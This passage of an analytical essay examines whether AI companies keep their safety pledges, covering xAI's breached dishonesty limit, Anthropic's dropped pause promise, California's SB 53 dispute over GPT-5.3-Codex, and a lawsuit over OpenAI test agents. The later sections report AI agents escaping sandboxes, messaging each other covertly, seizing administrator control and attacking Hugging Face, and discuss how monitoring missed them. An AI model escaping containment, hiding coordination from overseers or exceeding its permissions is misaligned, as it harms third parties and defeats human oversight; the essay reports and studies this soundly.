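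Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline only in form. According to Gallagher, it published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a more complete version six months later. Between the two versions, it released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety tests. Reporting on the release, Fortune (2025) noted that the Seoul pledge also included transparency about a model's capabilities and risks. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a safety report existed.

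### A limit that lasted a week

The framework that xAI published in August 2025 set a numerical limit that outsiders could check, which is rare in such documents. The company said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

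One week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI published this figure but did not acknowledge that the figure exceeded the limit. In passages quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI said the result was not a serious concern because the model was for coding and was not expected to be widely used as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) adds that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in abilities that could be used for harm, and calls the overall risk low.

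This explanation is a reasonable judgement about risk, but the release was still inconsistent with the rule. The quoted limit has no exception for coding models, and according to the same model card, people can use the model for general chat. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model may even be greater when it writes and runs code by itself.

The breach is good evidence about xAI's commitment to its pledge, because xAI had chosen both the test and the limit itself, and set aside the result within days. It does not show that the model was dangerous. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, thought the limit almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk.

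Later xAI models scored just under the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate for the next model, Grok 4 Fast, of 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model therefore met the limit only if xAI measured it with reasoning on. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or to adjust them until they passed this test.

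A dispute about Google shows how hard it is to check a promise that sets no numerical threshold. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said the earlier ones still applied, then added that Google had carried out further evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe. If so, Google kept its promise out of public view, but outsiders have only the spokesperson's word for it.

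### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards required for a more dangerous model are not ready.

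On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that no longer commits it to pause on its own. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these reports in some circumstances.

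The most detailed account of the reasons comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the revision at Anthropic. The old policy implied that models above certain thresholds would need protection from hackers working for governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". The company's staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and deciding that it had would have been extremely damaging to the company.

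Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Outsiders can't confirm this, and he is not a neutral witness, since he argued for the revision and is married to Anthropic's president. One earlier decision supports his view. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But those safeguards were a manageable burden, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would have done if it had faced a pause instead.

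Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave competition as a reason. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. This matches the earlier testing example when releasing first brings a large gain. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that this is a coordination problem at all, because he thinks some rivals would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity.

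Anthropic adds that it could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case it could make to governments and other companies. It also says the political climate had turned against regulation. Futurism calls the competitive argument spurious, arguing that Anthropic could have continued to lead by example. It also points out that the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off at the time over limits on the military use of its models. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the revision, because that dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the revision for about a year.

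Some people had relied on the old promise. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls that nearly every Anthropic employee he had discussed it with told him it was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies to such complaints that the policy always allowed for revision, including when competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

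### Weaker promises across the industry

The Future of Life Institute found in its index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some companies now make the promise depend on what competitors do.

The institute also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each statement applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. Until such an agreement exists, these statements require almost nothing of the companies, so they can't show whether a company would accept a loss for safety.

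For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades call for some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The experts also chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The finding about weakened promises is firmer than the grades, because anyone can compare a policy's old and new wording.

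Like the study of the White House commitments, the index relies mainly on what companies disclose. The institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful. It also says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this.

### What would have happened without the pledges

The companies' defenders can point to real changes. Twelve major developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, up from none in early 2023. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments report what their models can do. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies added bioweapons filters similar to those it had built. California, New York and the European Union then wrote the idea of a safety framework into law.

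Some of this would probably have happened without any pledge to a government. Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on reporting capabilities to market forces, because customers want to know what a model can do. Anthropic published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. Developers were also building more capable models and facing more public concern, which would have encouraged testing.

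The evidence that the Seoul pledge influenced companies is stronger for those that had no framework when they signed. The clearest sign is the timing of xAI's draft, which was full of placeholders and came out in the month when a framework was due. Without a deadline, xAI would have had little reason to publish it then. The pledge seems to have led xAI to publish a document before it had a policy.

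Comparing signatories with companies outside the pledge gives only weak evidence of its effect. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index were original Seoul signatories, and five of those seven have frameworks. Neither of the two companies outside the pledge, Alibaba and DeepSeek, has one. But both are Chinese, as is Z.ai, which signed but has no framework, so the difference may reflect national regulation more than the pledge.

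Only Karnofsky offers direct evidence that a voluntary policy changed work that outsiders could not see. He believes that Anthropic's models resist certain jailbreaks better than they would have without something like the policy. Researchers prioritized filters that block dangerous requests, largely because of pressure from the policy. Several departments then had to fit the filters into products, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. He thinks that without a declared goal, only some teams would have cared about this, and the protection would have been weak.

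The policy also led Anthropic to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large file of model weights. Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of effort, and worries it distracted from more ordinary security work.

Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who put that goal at risk met resistance. This explanation fits both the expressive account and fear of embarrassment. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, staff who were considering a change to them often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update. Expecting to give reasons in public seems to have influenced their private decisions. But this is the recollection of one senior insider at the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Karnofsky expects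 that such commitments would have little effect on a company that made them only to look good, and that it would abandon them when they became burdensome.

### Does rewriting a pledge show that it had force?

Anthropic's rewriting of its promise to pause can be read as evidence that the promise was constraining the company, since a company that feels free to ignore a promise has little reason to attract criticism by withdrawing it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and declared each new model safe enough, or defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It says it rejected looser definitions because they would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

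If a company openly rewrites a pledge, that is stronger evidence that the pledge constrained it when companies rarely rewrite pledges that never did. Suppose half of all pledges constrain companies, and companies openly rewrite 60% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then 75% of rewritten pledges had constrained the company. If a new law makes companies tidy up the other pledges too, so that they rewrite 60% of both kinds, the figure falls to 50%, the same as among all pledges, and rewriting is no longer evidence that a pledge constrained anyone. Anthropic had less need to tidy up, because it had already written a separate document to comply with California's law.

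Even if the promise influenced Anthropic, the company changed it before ever having to pause. Anthropic kept to the policy when that meant building filters at what it calls reasonable cost, and changed the policy when it expected the next steps to mean a long delay. In the model of cost, penalty and esteem described earlier, a pledge makes a company willing to bear a limited amount of extra cost. Anthropic's conduct fits that model well, and suggests that a voluntary pledge is least reliable when the safeguards it requires are most expensive.

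Publicly revising a pledge is still better than quietly ignoring it, because outsiders can object and other companies can see what has changed. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed Anthropic's new risk reports and public roadmap but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any clear moment to stop.

Anthropic has met at least one of its new, non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, almost three months before its target date. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, by comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders in its reward scheme.

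*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was nine months after the company dropped its written promise to pause. A company that had held back only because of that promise would not have done this, so the pause fits the idea that people at Anthropic hold the norm as their own. But it came after months of publicised incidents and calls for restraint across the industry, so concern for the company's reputation could also explain it. The pause also covered only the release of models, which the public can observe, while the old policy also covered the training of more powerful models, which the public can't observe.

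## What changed when company safety frameworks became legally binding?

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework can also break Californian law. So far the clearest changes are in what companies write. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for legal purposes, with safeguards less specific than those in their voluntary policies, and the first public dispute under the law was about what one phrase meant. It is much harder to tell whether developers have changed their testing or safeguards.

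### How SB 53 turns a company's own rules into duties

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably comply by disclosing that.

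Once the framework exists, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company does not follow it. A developer breaks the law by skipping a test it promised, even if no harm follows, but not by skipping a test it never promised.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. A company that sincerely misreads its own rules might therefore be penalized for breaking them but not for claiming to comply.

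A developer can change its framework without anyone's permission, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Suppose a company discovers on Monday that a model due out on Thursday lacks a promised safeguard. The statute appears to let the company remove the promise on Tuesday, release the model on Thursday, and publish the change and its reasons weeks later.

### Is OpenAI's framework voluntary or binding?

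California does not require OpenAI to promise any particular safeguard, but OpenAI must keep the promises in whichever document serves as its framework under SB 53. In press coverage, Nolan calls the company's Preparedness Framework an internal system for classifying risk and also describes OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, and both descriptions are partly right.

OpenAI has since named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published after the February dispute, as its framework under SB 53. It still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but says that framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. On this account, the newer document is binding, and the Preparedness Framework is voluntary wherever it goes further. The ban on misleading statements still applies to what OpenAI says in either document.

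It was less clear in February 2026 whether OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was its legal framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as written procedures for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework broadly fits that description. But it covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the Preparedness Framework was not OpenAI's legal framework in February, the company should already have published another one, because the law was in force. In Nolan's account of the dispute, OpenAI argued about what the document meant and did not deny that it was binding.

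### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, which means it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable and adopted the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests and had completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

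The Preparedness Framework contains a table that describes each capability, the harm it could cause and the safeguards it requires. For High capability in cybersecurity, it requires protection against theft and misuse. It also requires safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions.

The column on harm addresses how autonomous the model is, but the safeguards column does not. According to the harm column, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could prevent the company from tracking other risks if it also had long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

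OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. It had begun monitoring internal models five months earlier, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would therefore be inadequate for the formal safeguards report the framework describes. In a note, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy.

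By 10 February, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. According to Nolan, the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that indirect tests and its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy.

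The two interpretations lead to different results only if the model lacked that autonomy.

| Interpretation | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Misalignment safeguards not required | Required |
| The Midas Project's | Required | Required |

OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses the harm described beside it. If the harm depends on autonomy, a model without autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguard.

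But OpenAI also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims it can make to show that it has protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that the company had to demonstrate the lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process and could not use it as a reason to skip that process. The stricter interpretation also predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High cyber capability, though it adds "probably".

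Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The stricter interpretation fits the text better, but the table is unclear enough that OpenAI can defend its own.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was also mixed. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

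Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models, though it rarely deceived anyone. Apollo warned that this improvement might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, such as the one OpenAI relied on in its defence.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over escaped test agents, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance.

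In July, after OpenAI's models hacked another company, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

### From safeguards to wording

SB 53 makes a company liable for failing to follow its framework, so both sides in the February dispute concentrated on what OpenAI's framework required. Outsiders did not learn the answers to the most important practical questions: how widely OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.3-Codex, what it could access and whether the monitoring would have caught sabotage in time.

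An example shows why a company might prefer to work on the wording. Suppose OpenAI's lawyers think there is a 50% chance a court would adopt the stricter interpretation and a 20% chance the model has long-range autonomy. The safeguards are required if either is true. If the two are independent, the chance that the company needed the safeguards is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2), or 60%.

For its next model, the company could develop a reliable test of autonomy, which would lower the probability to 50% if it ruled autonomy out. It could instead rewrite the sentence to state OpenAI's interpretation clearly, which would lower the probability to 20%. With these invented figures, editing a sentence reduces the legal risk four times as much as better testing does, and costs far less. Putting the safeguards in place would remove the risk but would probably cost the most.

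Arguments about the wording of safety policies began before SB 53 took effect. In 2025, when an xAI model exceeded the company's own dishonesty limit, xAI defended it by saying that the model was meant for coding. But a legal duty gives both sides more reason to treat a safety policy like a contract.

### Google's two explanations for Deep Think

Google's dispute that month was partly about what counts as a new model. Google first said its existing risk evaluations covered the Deep Think update of 12 February 2026, then added that it had done further evaluations.

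The first explanation depended on the claim that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already evaluated. But a week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

Google's two explanations are compatible, because a company can rely on old evaluations and still run new ones as a precaution. But the first matters more under SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a report, with summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Google may not have needed a new report if Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more time to reason, but it should have published one by 12 February if Deep Think ran on a new model above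 the law's computing threshold.

The developer also has considerable control over this decision. AGORA's text of the law requires the developer's framework to explain how the company determines when a modification is large enough to require a report. A company can therefore choose its safety promises and help decide which releases they cover.

Outsiders could not check the second explanation. But SB 53 gives a spokesperson a reason to be careful about making such a claim, because a false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty. The law did not require Google to show the evaluations to the people who asked about them.

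### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy then in force, and defines risk tiers without binding the company to particular safeguards for each. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy, which it had kept separate from the legal framework. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow.

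OpenAI's two frameworks differ in a similar way, although its legal document is broader in some respects.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
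| Response to a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Specified types of safeguard, including protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" measures, with none specified for this level |
| Response to a model that can break into many well-defended critical systems without human help | Stop further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" measures, with no specific rule to stop development |
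| Internal use | Specific rules for some models | Covers internal use "in some cases" |

OpenAI copied the definitions of its two highest capability levels for cyberattacks into the legal framework almost word for word, but left out the specific safeguards attached to them. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company decides what is acceptable. If this had been OpenAI's only framework in February, the Midas Project could not have made the same accusation, because the document does not require misalignment safeguards at the High level.

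### Did the law make companies promise less?

One interpretation of these cases is that making the frameworks legally binding led companies to promise less and argue more. Suppose a company has promised a safeguard that costs $20 million and expects to occasionally miss its own standard. It can pay for more reliable compliance, risk a $1 million fine for each violation, or leave the promise out of its legal framework, which costs little beyond legal fees.

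A separate document for legal commitments could also protect ambitious voluntary promises. If Anthropic had been allowed only one framework, it might have removed every goal it wasn't sure it could achieve. With two, it could still publish more demanding goals, but the public could not rely on SB 53 to enforce them.

The timing also suggests the law is only part of the explanation. OpenAI published the disputed table in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so it probably did not choose the vague wording with this law in mind. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of competition and the difficulty of meeting its own security standards, and it had already left that promise out of its legal framework.

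On a more favourable interpretation, the law makes companies explain themselves on the record. OpenAI has now stated in writing that its internal monitoring was not adequate for a formal safeguards report and that it lacked a robust test of long-range autonomy. It has also accepted that a model with both that autonomy and High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards, and it would find this hard to deny if a later model were clearly autonomous.

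The Attorney General can compare such statements with internal records in later enforcement. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK. Before SB 53, a company that broke its voluntary framework mainly risked embarrassment. The law adds specific penalties for breaking the framework and for misleading the public about it.

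But OpenAI's explanations are weak evidence that the law changed what the company does when no one is watching. OpenAI published system cards before SB 53. Its internal monitoring began around September 2025, several months before the law took effect, and grew out of earlier work to detect deception before the release of GPT-5. The law may have encouraged OpenAI to continue or expand the monitoring, but the timing doesn't clearly show that it did.

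OpenAI's view of SB 53 changed during 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against the law in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its models hacked another company, it asked California to strengthen security requirements throughout development and to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risks from internal use, but does not require this kind of monitoring.

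OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that already bears such costs benefits if its rivals must bear them too. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect established developers from newer competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary. The request therefore shows that OpenAI wanted the rule to apply to others, but not whether it would keep the safeguards if nobody could check.

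### The case for leaving the details to companies

The AI policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's lack of detailed safety requirements. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. California's legislators intended a similar approach. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", reliant on transparency to ensure safety and accountability, and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

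The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives Ball's argument some support. In February 2026, ten months after adding long-range autonomy to its framework, even OpenAI had no reliable test for it. A legislature that had written such a test into law in 2025 would probably have chosen a poor one, and could not have corrected it as quickly as a company can.

Ball's argument is less convincing as a defence of letting companies interpret their own rules. OpenAI wrote the framework, decided what the disputed words meant and judged whether its model met the condition. California could leave the technical details to developers and still have someone else settle disagreements about wording before a release.

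Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she doesn't want companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an independent expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would set the required results and license competing private bodies to work out how developers should achieve them. Either arrangement would make it harder for a company to remove an inconvenient safeguard from its legal framework, but would need an organisation with enough expertise to keep up with the developers.

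### What the European rules add

The European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. These fines can be far larger than those under California's SB 53, so companies have more reason to follow the European rules. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice.

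Some promises in OpenAI's document apply only in Europe. There, OpenAI commits to updating a model's safety report if it has reason to believe the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds it has not followed the Code, it will draft and carry out a plan to correct the problem. The document contains no such promise for SB 53.

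The Code also seems to have affected which risks OpenAI covers. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through other policies. The newer document includes harmful manipulation, probably because the Code does, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", sets no detailed risk tiers for manipulation and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

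These differences in what OpenAI promises do not show that it behaves differently. Comparing Europe and California directly would be difficult, because a developer can test a model once and release it in both places. If European fines led to better testing, Californians would benefit too, and the comparison would show no difference.

Comparing conduct before and after August 2026 would not isolate the effect of the rules either, because OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards when the Commission's powers took effect, after its models had hacked another company in July. Better evidence could come from work that OpenAI promises only for Europe, such as the six-monthly reviews. If internal records showed that it carried them out thoroughly, the European rules would be the most likely reason, though the size of the fines would make it hard to attribute the work to the norm itself.

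## What has later come to light about conduct inside AI companies?

OpenAI staff noticed in May and again in June 2026 that experimental models were getting around the company's controls, and the work continued. In July the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about those weeks comes from OpenAI, which published its account after the breach became public. Lapses come to light more often than compliance, so this case and the others below can show how lapses happen but not how common they are.

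### OpenAI's decisions before the breach

OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they need. It runs these tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be closed off from the internet. Between May and July, AI agents (models that act by using software tools) escaped these sandboxes, worked together without permission and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents were also leaving messages for each other on an internal software service. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

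Other staff had seen the same thing by then. In a technical report published with that post on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the agents using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

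The service crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online within hours. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

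The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on 20 July it connected what it found with the attack.

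OpenAI wrote in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". The first wording comes close to admitting fault and would be harder to defend in court than the second.

### Why no one was monitoring the tests

Before July, OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work and to flag signs of cheating or sabotage. It ran these monitors on many of its largest training runs and on a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

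The monitors OpenAI had in July would probably have done worse than that estimate suggests. While investigating the breach, the company used what it had learned from the incident to make them better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The older version might have sent an alert later or not at all. Even a prompt alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June staff received an alert and let the test continue.

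OpenAI gives several reasons for the gaps, including that the tests were supposed to measure the most a model could do. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left out the safeguards it uses for released models. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to remove filters that block hacking, because testers would learn little about that ability if the model refused every task. It is a weaker reason to leave out monitoring, because testers can monitor a model without stopping it from attempting the task.

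Another reason was habit, as OpenAI's monitoring had historically focused more on models that staff used for coding than on research work. The company had also tested the sandbox and believed it would contain the agents, but they found flaws that nobody knew about. Finally, OpenAI says this kind of behaviour is not clearly either a safety or a security problem, so responding to it may require several specialist teams. The company has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test.

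These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI wrote them when it was facing public criticism and possible legal action. It also left out the most useful detail about 27 June, the reason the on-call staff thought the test could continue. The staff may have thought the activity was harmless, lacked the authority to stop the test, or worried about the consequences of a delay.

OpenAI's customers were using models with safeguards that its own researchers had switched off. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that accompany ChatGPT. The test required some of that difference in safeguards, so the lack of outside observation does not fully explain it. Still, an outsider could have learned little about OpenAI's internal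 practice by examining its released products.

### Did the framework cover the tests?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned models in "large-scale internal deployment". The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had been about which models the requirement covered, but the events of July raised the more basic question of whether a hacking test counts as deployment.

In everyday language, a company deploys a model internally when its staff use it for their work. On that reading, OpenAI's promise covered the coding agents but not the hacking tests. Its monitoring was similar, covering most of the coding work and none of these tests. The company may therefore have kept to the wording of its promise while leaving the more dangerous activity unmonitored. The match could also be a coincidence, because a company introducing a new monitor has good practical reasons to start with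 the work its staff do most.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, takes a stricter view, alleging that OpenAI failed to run the continuous, robust monitoring its framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that draws on the complaint. If a court accepts this, OpenAI broke its own policy where no outsider could have noticed.

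On either reading, the framework did not lead OpenAI to protect the public from its most dangerous testing. A developer that had internalised the norm behind the rule would have considered where a misaligned model could do the most harm, and an obvious case is an experimental model that is trying to hack while its usual safeguards are off.

OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that its internal monitoring had limits, but its first statement about the breach, on 21 July, was more reassuring. OpenAI wrote that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment", and did not mention that a team had seen an agent on the internet in May or that staff had let a test continue in June.

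### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has tested these claims.

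According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control. The company says it reviewed millions of records of its models' work after the breach, so 80 isolated lapses would be a tiny fraction. But a single incident can involve hundreds of agents, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

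Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire, though International Business Times UK puts it in October. NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, these claims would weaken the case that the company's August disclosures were a sign of openness.

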